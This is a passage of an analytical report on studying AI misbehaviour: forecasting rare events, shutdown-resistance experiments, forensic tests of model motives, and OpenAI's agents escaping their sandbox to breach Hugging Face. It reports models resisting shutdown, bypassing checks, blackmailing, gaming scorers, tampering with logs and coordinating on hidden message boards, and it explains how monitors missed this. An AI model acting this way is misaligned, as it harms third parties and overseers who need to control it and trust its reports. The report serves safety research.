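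### Why a count makes the cap repairable

Statisticians call these capped readings censored, because we know only that each was at least 100. If analysts know how many readings hit the cap, they can still estimate the slope. In the example, about 1,000 runs exceed 10, and about 100 of those hit the cap. A tenfold increase in severity therefore makes an event ten times rarer, which is the 1/x rule. Extending the rule beyond the cap predicts that the most severe reading in a million runs will be about a million, usually to within a factor of two.

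This repair depends on the same rule holding above the cap. The record would be identical whether all 100 capped readings were really 101 or ten million. The analyst can use the count to estimate how often severe events happen, but has to assume how severe they can get.

Discarding readings above a limit without counting them truncates the data. An analyst who knows that the limit was 100, and is willing to assume a power law throughout, can still estimate the slope from the readings below it. About 500 runs fall between 10 and 20, 250 between 20 and 40, and 125 between 40 and 80, as the 1/x rule predicts. But the same readings would also appear if nothing above 100 had happened. The analyst can infer that readings are missing only by assuming that the power law continues above 100, and can't check that assumption because any readings there were discarded. Keeping a count of the discarded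 readings would make the data censored instead of truncated.

A limit on measuring low values does much less harm to this kind of forecast. When Jones and colleagues sampled 100 answers per prompt, most prompts with an elicitation probability far below 1% had an estimated probability of zero. Their method still worked because it uses only the ten highest probabilities, but they could not use the bell-curve method on these data because it needs all of them.

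### One faulty reading among the ten

Keeping every reading is also risky, because each of the ten points behind a forecast strongly affects it. If a logging error adds one reading of ten million to the severity example, the line through the new top ten becomes much too flat, and the forecast for a million runs jumps from one million to about 10^15, a billion times too high.

Elicitation probabilities can't exceed 1, but a grading error can distort forecasts based on them just as badly. A grader that looks for a key term may count a refusal that mentions the term as an example of the behaviour. If such a mistake gave the top prompt in the earlier example a probability of 90%, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts would rise from 1 in 60 to near certainty.

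An analyst who can't yet tell whether the reading of ten million is real can treat it as censored, counting it as the highest but ignoring its size. The forecast is then about 11 million. If the reading was false, that is still too high, but far closer to the correct value than 10^15. Removing the reading would bring the forecast back to a million, which is right only if the reading was a fault. Under the 1/x rule, a genuine reading that large would appear in about one in 1,000 tests of this size, so the analyst needs to examine the run before deciding.

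## Alarming actions in experiments: intent, confusion or chance

Once engineers have established that a model did something alarming, the right response depends on why it did it. The post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes the code that monitors it. If the model was only trying to speed up the program, it made a mistake, and a simple rule requiring user approval for destructive commands should prevent another. If it was trying to escape monitoring, it would look for a way around that rule, and the developer would need stronger and more expensive protection.

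### Models that avoided being switched off

In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, found that some models sabotaged a shutdown and kept working. Each model was solving maths problems on a simulated computer and had to run a small program to get the next problem. Partway through, a message warned that requesting another problem would trigger a shutdown. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

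*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes Palisade's tests of thirteen leading models. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When Palisade told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When Palisade added that this applied even if it interfered with the current task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its rate fell to 2% only when Palisade told it that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

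Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda suspected that the models were confused about which instruction to follow. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* describes their similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran each version 1,000 times and counted the model as compliant only if its next step was to request another problem, which would shut it down.

| Version of the experiment | Complied at once |
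|---|---|
| instructions don't mention shutdown | 7% |
| instructions tell the model to comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| instructions add that shutdown comes before everything else, and that the model should keep requesting problems | 100% |
| same, but the model also learns that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

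This count is stricter than Palisade's, because a model that looked through some files and then complied would still fail. Some of what Gemini did was harmless, such as trying to submit its answers early, but it also tried to rename the shutdown script or remove the permission to run it. Whenever Gemini was warned to comply but didn't, its chain of thought mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. In 89% of those runs, it also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. One of the team compared this to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early, and many players would assume the voice was part of the game.

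The last row of the table is the best evidence against a survival drive. If Gemini had been trying to stay switched on for its own sake, finishing the maths should not have made it so willing to stop. The team also found full compliance from o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs of each of the last three versions. But finding no resistance in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, and the team did not test Grok 4, the model that had resisted most strongly. Palisade's clarified instructions also worked less well in the team's set-up than the team's own instructions did. The team accepts that the models might have a mild preference for self-preservation that this experiment is too noisy to detect.

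Palisade largely agrees about the motive. Its director, Jeffrey Ladish, attributes the behaviour to a strong drive to complete tasks, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *All Compute Is Food*. But Palisade's researchers don't think unclear instructions explain all of it. They found that resistance increased when they moved the instruction to allow shutdown from the user's message to the developer's prompt, which models are generally supposed to give more weight. In February 2026, Palisade also reported shutdown resistance in a robot controlled by a language model. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced but did not eliminate it in simulated trials.

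People still disagree about how worrying a drive to complete tasks is. One reader of the DeepMind post argued that a model doesn't need to value survival to be dangerous, because almost any task is easier to finish if nobody switches the model off. Developers can forbid harmful shortcuts in the instructions, but only those they think of beforehand. A defender of the analysis replied that developers can manage this danger if models reliably obey limits written in plain language. But the defender conceded that a general instruction to follow the user's intent would probably not have stopped the resistance here, because the model did not know what the user intended. This limitation matters because a real operator may need to stop an agent in a situation that nobody foresaw when writing its instructions.

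### When ignoring a stop request is sensible

Thorstad warns against drawing broad conclusions from a single study of a single task. In October 2026, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues published more varied evidence in *ShutdownMod*. They took records of coding agents at work, inserted a request to stop at one of ten points, and asked a model what it would do next. They ran 63,000 tests across seven models, 150 tasks and six wordings of the request. The models could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from a trusted operator.

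Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the second set. No model complied every time across all three.

These rates were much higher when the models couldn't check who had sent the request. On the second set of tasks, Qwen's rate rose to 47.5%, and the rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from 0% to 23%. An agent that obeys unsigned messages is easy to sabotage, though a monitor might record ignoring them as shutdown resistance. Biyani and colleagues hid 32 stop requests in files and database results that the agents read as they worked. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of them, Fable 5 obeyed one and Qwen none. An agent that ignores a stop request in such a test may therefore be guarding against prompt injection, which is text planted in what a model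 reads in order to hijack it.

Doubt about the sender can't explain every failure. In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the system had confirmed the signature. In one test, the model Kimi K3 verified a shutdown request and then postponed the shutdown because it had fixed the bug but not yet submitted the fix. That looks like the drive to complete tasks that Ladish describes. Some other failures may have been slips. In 18.5% of the failures in the developers' sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing.

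### Testing a motive

Researchers have begun to develop a method for this kind of investigation, called model forensics or model incrimination. *Model Incrimination* sets out a two-step protocol. Investigators first read the model's chain of thought for possible explanations of what it did, then change the instructions or the environment to test each explanation. They have no record of the model's true motive to check their answer against, so they accept a motive only when independent experiments agree. Two experiments that both rely on the model's own account would not be independent, because the same false account could mislead both.

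*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes how the investigators applied this to Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They asked it to add an automatic check for type errors, a common kind of programming error, and then commit (save) a small file to the project. The project already contained many type errors, so the new check blocked the commit. Kimi could either fix them all or break its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs. In its chain of thought, Kimi often mentioned that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

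That suggested laziness. If Kimi was being lazy, it should cheat less often when it had fewer errors to fix, and the rate of workarounds did fall smoothly as the investigators reduced the number of errors. They also considered whether Kimi had misunderstood the task and thought it was supposed to leave the errors alone. If so, it should sometimes have advised doing that when they described the same situation as someone else's, but it never did. These two results support each other well because the first depends on what Kimi did and the second on what it thought another person should do.

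The investigators still had to find out whether Kimi knew that the user would object. A model that knew this might try to hide the workaround, so they let Kimi choose between a narrow review of its work, which would have missed the workaround, and a broad one that would have caught it. Kimi was no more likely to choose the narrow review after cheating than after doing the job properly.

The investigators concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, but they warned that they could easily be wrong. Kimi might have recognised the test, misunderstood the choice, or known that the user would object and been unwilling to cover it up. Suppose an investigator starts with a 20% suspicion that Kimi knew the user would object, and thinks the cover-up test has a 60% chance of missing this if it is true. Finding no cover-up lowers the suspicion only to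 about 13%. Repeating the test a thousand times wouldn't help much, because every run would have the same weakness.

The case also blurs the distinction between a mistake and misalignment. Kimi seems to have taken the shortcut deliberately, and its advice about other people shows that it could recognise the right course. But its chain of thought contained excuses, such as the claim that its approach was more proper than the user's. People can break a rule while persuading themselves that nobody would really mind, and it's unclear whether that counts as a mistake or as misalignment.

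A second case involving Kimi K2 Thinking shows how hard it is to change only one thing in an experiment. The model had to write instructions that would make an older model better at maths, and it often copied in answers from the practice questions. When the investigators made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this, it stopped. They attributed the original behaviour to poor judgement. That may be right, but writing these notes could also have made the model act as though someone was checking.

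### Why a model reported its employer

Counterfactual tests can also show how much each of several motives contributed to an action. Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking investment for a company. A legal review in the company's files revealed that its main client was a security agency in Myanmar that used the product to track ethnic minorities. In 65% of runs, the model added a warning about this to the email, which Aditya and Gerson counted as whistleblowing. When they replaced the surveillance material with something mundane, the model never added a warning.

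Removing only the ethical content cut the rate from 65% to 35%, about three times the effect of removing any other single factor. Legal risk and harm to investors also mattered, and the rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several factors together. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference while the other motives were present, but it lowered the rate from 18% to 13% once the researchers had removed them. An investigator who tested each factor separately would have concluded that the country was irrelevant.

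The drop from 65% to 35% is good evidence that the ethical content mattered, but ethics alone may not account for the whole drop. A legal review that doesn't mention persecution also describes a safer investment, so removing the ethical content may have weakened the financial motive too. The recipient's identity had an even larger effect. Kimi disclosed the problem in 88% of emails to the company's board, but in only 29% of those to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. If its main aim had been to stop the abuses, it should have warned the regulator more often. Aditya and Gerson conclude that the recipient's financial stake partly explains the differences.

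Removing the ethical content had the largest effect, but Kimi's own explanations would not have revealed this. Kimi gave many reasons at once, and ethics was not the most common.

It's also debatable whether this behaviour is bad. The user asked for a compelling pitch, and Kimi undermined it by telling investors something they had good reason to know. *Propensity Inference* (2026) acknowledges the same difficulty with some of its tests, including one in which a model can report apparent espionage by its parent company to someone claiming to be from the US Department of Justice. Even if an investigation establishes why a model made such a report, people will still disagree about whether it should have.

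### Splitting errors into consistent and random parts

Some failures may have no motive worth finding. Because of the randomness in how it writes, a model may delete a file in one run and leave it alone in the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is random in this sense. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

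error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from one another. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

For coding tasks, each test of the code was scored as a pass or a fail. If a model fails a test with probability p, its average squared error is p, its squared bias is p², and its variance is p(1 − p), so the random share of the error is 1 − p. Over many tests, the random share also depends on how the failures are spread, so two models with the same failure rate can have different random shares. A model that fails each of ten tests 10% of the time has a random share of 90%, while one that always fails the same test and passes the other nine has a random share of zero.

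Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more random their errors became. Harder tasks take longer, which might have explained this, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were much more random.

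The effect of size was mixed, as larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions but more random on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias shrank faster than their variance, meaning that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably. The researchers predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents and is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

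The measurements are useful, but they don't justify that much confidence about the model's goals. A behaviour can be rare because it acts on a motive only some of the time. Applying the pass-or-fail arithmetic to earlier cases shows the problem.

| Behaviour | How often | Consistent part | Random part | Random share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't comply at once with the shutdown, under the original instructions | 93% | 0.865 | 0.065 | 7% |
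| Kimi K2 Thinking works around the check | 13% | 0.017 | 0.113 | 87% |
| An imaginary model deliberately sabotages one task in 100 | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99% |

Gemini's behaviour probably came from unclear instructions, although it looks like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Kimi's rose and fell with the amount of work there was to avoid, even though it looks like noise. The saboteur's behaviour looks the most random, but a careful saboteur would deliberately act only rarely.

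A model can also pursue one goal in different ways. Gemini tried to submit early, read the shutdown script or rename it. All of these actions could help it finish or save its work, but they would have counted as incoherent under a measure of how much its actions varied. Hägele and colleagues measured results in most of their experiments, which avoids part of this problem. But open-ended safety questions had no single right answer to compare responses with, so for those they measured how much the wording and content of the answers varied.

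They acknowledge other limits. Their tasks had clear targets, and they don't think the models' training had rewarded the wrong thing. If it had, they expect consistent error would come to dominate as models improved. The models they tested all came out in 2025, so extending the trend to much more capable ones is speculative.

Repeating a task reveals more about motive if the investigator also varies the conditions. Suppose a model cheats in 10% of runs overall, but in 1% when it has reason to think someone is checking and 19% when it doesn't. That difference suggests strategy, even though the overall rate looks like chance. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends looking for patterns like this when single runs are too ambiguous to interpret.

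Separating bias from variance is also useful in practice because random errors are easier to correct than systematic ones. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers. Averaging works for exam questions, but it can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a customer's database.

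### Which explanation deserves the benefit of the doubt

Investigators have good reason to expect an innocent explanation for alarming behaviour. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases that turned out to have one. Claude Opus 4.5 appeared to deceive a user by inventing search results, but it had mistaken the real results, which contained false and damaging claims about Anthropic, for a prompt injection. DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on a maths test, apparently because it read a document about the consequences of a high score as an instruction to underperform. In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it in 86% of runs. The rate fell to 18% when researchers removed a line telling it to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals.

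Many alarming results also come from tests that researchers designed to provoke them. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, calls these stress tests and says they are easy to misread. Anthropic (2026) likewise says its summer simulations show what it found when it actively looked for misalignment. Thorstad points out that Palisade's experiments involved no significant harm, and thinks most of the results from the twelve models other than Grok 4 might count as evidence against widespread shutdown resistance. Repeated false alarms about scheming AI, reported as sensational stories, will also make people slower to believe a true one.

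But ten innocent explanations out of ten are only limited evidence that real alarms are rare. Even if the ten cases were a random sample of alarms, the result would be compatible with up to about 26% of all alarms being real (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). The sample wasn't random, because the cases were chosen to show that innocent explanations are common. Also, nobody has used these methods to confirm a real case of dangerous misalignment in an ordinary model, so nobody knows how often they would detect one.

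Some of the explanations are also less innocent than the label suggests. Without the instruction, Claude Opus 4.1 still blackmailed people in 18% of runs. Claude Mythos Preview was overzealous about completing users' tasks and took risky actions they would not have endorsed. If it knew they would object, this was misalignment by the post's definition, even if it was trying to help. An investigator who tries enough rewordings will usually find one that makes a behaviour disappear. Finding one shows that the behaviour is sensitive to instructions, which could be true of a mistake or a deliberate act.

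Habitually excusing alarming actions as accidents would be most dangerous with a capable model that really was misaligned. Such a model would probably act when its behaviour could pass for an accident, so an investigator who accepted the first plausible accident would clear it. Requiring proof of intent before taking any precaution would therefore help such a model. A developer can restrict an agent's permissions and preserve its files while the cause is still unknown, and require strong evidence only before concluding that the model meant harm.

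Researchers can check whether the methods are biased towards innocence by testing them on models whose motives they already know. The post describes a rough attempt at this, using a task in which an agent has to repay a friend. In one version, the agent has secret instructions to send the money to an address that differs from the friend's by one letter. In the other, the researchers replace the friend's address with the wrong one throughout the record, so the agent honestly sends the money there. A good forensic report should incriminate the first agent and clear the second.

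### Incidents that investigators can't replay

All these counterfactual tests require investigators to recreate the original situation. They need at least the full record of messages and a copy of the files as they were at the time. If the agent used live websites or other outside services, those may have changed since. Investigators could use another language model to imitate the missing services, but its replies might differ in the detail that mattered. They also can't have the same agents repeat their attack on Hugging Face itself under slightly different instructions. The work is slow, so a developer can investigate only a small share of alerts.

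Even a perfect replay can mislead if the model recognises it as a test. Aditya and Gerson distinguish a model that notices that a situation seems artificial from one that works out what the test is measuring and changes its behaviour to suit. They found nearly the same rate of whistleblowing whether or not Kimi mentioned a test, which suggests that it noticed the artificiality without adjusting its behaviour. But they could detect this awareness only when Kimi mentioned it. Awareness doesn't always make a model behave better, as researchers have seen Gemini models work out which misaligned action a test was designed to detect and then take it deliberately. Biyani and colleagues found that outside judges were less likely to recognise tests built from real developers' sessions than tests built from benchmarks, so realistic records should make replays harder to recognise.

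Investigators also depend on the chain of thought, particularly for ideas about what to test. Without seeing DeepSeek R1's reasoning, they would probably not have guessed that it had mistaken a document for an instruction. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind argues that even a perfect tool for answering yes-or-no questions about a model's behaviour could not replace the chain of thought, because the investigator would still have to think of the right question. Future models may reason in a form that people can't read, and current ones sometimes give no reason for their actions. In one of Biyani and colleagues' sets of programming tasks, models offered no justification in 52% of the cases where they failed to stop.

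## The alerts before the Hugging Face attack

Investigating an agent's motive can take weeks, but someone who receives an alert about a running agent has to decide quickly whether to stop it. Several times in May, June and July 2026, OpenAI's staff saw agents using an internal server in ways nobody had intended, and each time the company's tests or training continued or soon resumed. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report on the attack, published on 26 August, allows a comparison between what the company knew at each point and what it worked out afterwards.

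### The test and the shared server

Nearly all the attackers were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the most its models could do. It ran each agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with no direct access to the internet.

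The agents still needed to install ordinary software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from Artifactory, an internal package server (a store of ready-made software). Many agents shared a login, and the server didn't keep their activity separate, so one agent could leave a file there and another could read it. OpenAI lets agents delegate work to each other in some training and tests, but it meant most agents to stay isolated.

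According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and did not intend to release it.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff knew at the time | What investigators found later |
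|---|---|---|
| 8 to 13 May | no alert reported | agents that lacked files they needed had begun leaving notes on the server |
| about 26 May | one team saw an agent using the message board, and some disallowed internet access | agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the server |
| 27 June | ExploitGym agents had swept the network and were using the server as a message board and stepping stone | agents had become administrators of the server the day before |
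| 4 to 6 July | the server had crashed, and intruders had administrator-level control of it | the research model had trained while the message board and internet route were open |
| 7 to 8 July | tests had resumed on a rebuilt server | agents reached the internet again within hours |
| 11 to 13 July | no alert reported | about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face |
| 16 to 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in | OpenAI's agents were responsible |
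| 19 to 20 July | an alert led staff to ExploitGym, and then to Hugging Face | a different internal model had also gained administrator access on 19 July |

### Notes on the server in May

On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible task: completing a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the package server, and left a file there. Four days later, another agent that was missing a data file wrote a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* dates the earliest relevant activity to 8 May, but OpenAI's own timeline records an agent writing a file to the server on 20 April.

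OpenAI reports no alert about these notes. Anyone who saw a stray file on a package server could reasonably have thought it was left over from a software installation. Reading it would have ruled that out, because installation software doesn't generate requests in English addressed to another program.

By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the server, partly using information from the message board. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the board and internet access that should not have been possible. OpenAI doesn't say which team this was or whom it told. A wrong setting could have explained the access, since OpenAI allowed some training runs to reach the internet through a controlled service. The team could have tested this by comparing each run's permissions with its connections. If a run had no permission and its traffic passed through the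 package server, the agent had found its own way out.

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* interprets the report as saying that OpenAI knew in late May that models were exploiting a flaw to get online. The report says only that the team saw the access, and the team may not have known how the agents had obtained it.

Also on 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in, agents in an unrelated training run found login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and used them to create pages on the site. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone noticed at the time, and it has no evidence that this contributed to the July attack.

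### The port sweep of 27 June

On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep in its research environment. Attackers often run port sweeps before a break-in, trying many connections to find out which services respond. The responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package server to leave each other messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

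OpenAI doesn't give the responders' reasons, but the obvious one is that ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so security alerts were to be expected. That would explain an attack on the program an agent had been told to break into. It doesn't explain the evidence the responders already had that agents were exploring the company's research network and that agents that were supposed to be isolated were exchanging messages.

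They could also have checked the server's list of administrators. Agents had created two administrator accounts the day before, and nobody at OpenAI would have recognised them.

A monitor for a hacking test is hard to design because the expected behaviour looks much like dangerous behaviour. If the monitor is configured only with the fact that a hacking test is running, it has to ignore most of the activity or raise constant false alarms. Adding a list of which machine each agent may attack lets it ignore attacks on that machine and report everything else.

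### The outage and the restart

Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the package server and it stopped working. Overload is a common fault, and restarting the server would probably have ended the outage. But when OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 5 July, the responders looked inside the server. They found an unauthorised user account, settings that had been changed, and added programs that could run commands. Heavy traffic couldn't have created the account, so the responders correctly concluded that someone had taken administrator-level control.

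They quickly took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July, OpenAI had brought a rebuilt server online, blocked the flaw and reported it to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. OpenAI restarted the cyber tests on 7 July.

These repairs would have been enough if the problem had been one flaw in one program. But according to OpenAI's report, the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. One team had seen the board in May, and the on-call responders had seen it on 27 June. Nobody had intended to filter out this information, but it did not reach the people deciding whether to restart.

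A small trial could have shown whether the problem was the flaw or the agents' tendency to look for flaws. OpenAI could have run a few dozen of the same agents on the same tasks with the rebuilt server, while someone watched their connections. Instead, according to METR, it started at least tens of thousands. The earliest runs that METR examined began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and agents reached an outside website about three hours later, so a trial lasting one evening might have been enough.

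Rebuilding the server erased the agents' messages but did not change the research model, which had trained during the weeks when the message board and the route to the internet were open. By the afternoon of 8 July, its agents had found another way to leave messages.

### The attack and the link to OpenAI

On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent that had escaped its sandbox, but the agent found another way out. The next day, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. Early on 11 July, agents got a Hugging Face server to reveal confidential data, and 26 minutes later they had posted some of the company's own credentials on the board. That afternoon they began running commands on its machines. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access to several groups of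 servers. In all, they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI reports no alert on any of those days. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and on 17 July OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI knew by then that intruders linked to its tests had recently taken over the package server. Searching its agents' traffic for connections to Hugging Face would have been an easy precaution.

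At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool reported unusual activity by accounts connected with the package server. The responders traced it to ExploitGym again. This time they began to stop the runs, at 17:37, more than five hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents had read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's cloud systems, including credentials for the security tool itself, and had taken control of the machine running their test environment.

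Nothing yet connected this alert to Hugging Face. On 20 July, the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after its own investigation, in which it had also found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's server. Because the two companies had investigated separately, their matching records left little doubt that the alert and the attack were connected.

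OpenAI (2026) announced its agents' involvement on 21 July. By its account, it told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection. The delay described in the title of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* came from OpenAI's failure to notice what its agents were doing. That is arguably more worrying than keeping quiet, which the title could suggest the company had done.

### Impossible tasks and real cheating

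ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 (22%) of which no model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The other 700 made up 7%, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47).

Many of the tasks that no model had solved were probably impossible rather than just very hard. METR cites an estimate by the test's creators that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. That would make at least 269 tasks impossible, including at least 71 that models had supposedly solved. Either the estimate is too high or models got some of the flags by other means. The second explanation is plausible because, as METR understands it, OpenAI's scoring checked only whether the flag was right, not how the agent got it.

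The impossible tasks were a set-up fault, and they help explain why agents looked for another way to pass. But the agents could have reported that they were stuck. Their instructions allowed them to exploit only the specified weakness, and METR found that they often recognised they were acting outside the task. One wrote in its chain of thought: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The behaviour was genuine, and in that agent's case it was also misalignment, because breaking into another company's servers after reasoning like this is not an innocent mistake.

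The test also gave some agents far more time to reason than OpenAI's products allow, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join the message board. The rate of misbehaviour in ExploitGym is therefore a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use. It is more useful for judging what could happen if customers gave similar agents long, difficult jobs.

### How training encouraged it

After the attack, OpenAI reviewed the chains of thought and actions from millions of past runs and found that cheating had become more common during the training runs that contributed to the attack. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it, and received the reward for a correct answer. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, which the website offered no way to set. The agent gave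 itself full control of the computer and changed the time directly, and training rewarded that as well.

In one of the training runs behind the research model, agents increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data that other agents were not supposed to have, rose sharply. A monitor that tracked only the total would have shown little change while the problem was getting worse.

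OpenAI could have looked for these trends before July, but its chain-of-thought monitoring had focused on its internal use of models for coding. The company did far less monitoring of research runs, where the behaviour was developing.

### METR and Redwood Research's investigation

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. Over six days at the company, they analysed about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) puts the number of agents on the message board in the thousands, but METR's count is more reliable because it comes from the transcripts.

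A few of the 700 agents made the important discoveries and posted them, and some coordinated by assigning work to others, so the agents did not each decide independently to attack Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined. The attack is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent working alone would do the same. It does show how quickly a rare idea can spread once one agent has it, and that agents that can communicate can be dangerous even if each one is very unlikely to have such an idea.

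METR and OpenAI describe the motive differently. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. According to METR, the agents already knew how to produce the flag for any task, which they had worked out within hours of finding the message board. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. METR says most attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

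METR's account has more detailed evidence, though the two motives often overlapped. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. About 60 mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or records. An AI model did this sorting, and METR had no time to check it carefully.

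The agents were also wrong about the scorer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted their forged flags and passed. OpenAI would then have had to explain an impossibly high test score, and might never have learned what the agents were willing to do to get it.

The agents' efforts to fool the scorer also affected the evidence. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made the record show one command while the computer ran another. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two organisations may be referring to different copies of the record. If METR is right about the copies it read, genuine behaviour caused a measurement fault, and an investigator who discarded the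 damaged records would have lost evidence of the tampering.

Some agents hesitated. One recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. But such concerns rarely changed what agents did. METR's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them tried to do so.

### The limits of METR's remit

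OpenAI set the investigation's dates as 26 June to 13 July, but METR saw almost nothing from before 7 July. The investigation's scope excluded the events in May, the break-in to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, the company's safeguards, its handling of the incident and how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI is therefore the only source for how its staff interpreted the early alerts, and no independent investigator has published a check of its account.

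OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says the company removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits for the analysis. It could not run the research model, so it could not do counterfactual tests. It also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts. METR acknowledges that it might not have noticed if the model's analysis was deliberately misleading.

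A comment on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* posted to the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for these terms and called for the kind of access that the NTSB has. The comparison is good because the NTSB's investigation of the Tempe crash covered Uber's management and procedures as well as its software.

### "Outlier scenario" or failure of response

OpenAI describes the attack as misaligned behaviour in "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The events it names are impossible tasks, models that kept working for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goal.

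The scale of the attack was unusual, and OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. But the conditions were not rare. About a fifth of the tasks had never been solved, OpenAI had deliberately trained the research model to persist, and agents had been leaving each other messages since May. On 8 July, agents started two message boards within hours of each other, and the agent that started the second didn't know about the first. Since agents kept inventing ways to message each other independently, they probably have a tendency to do so.

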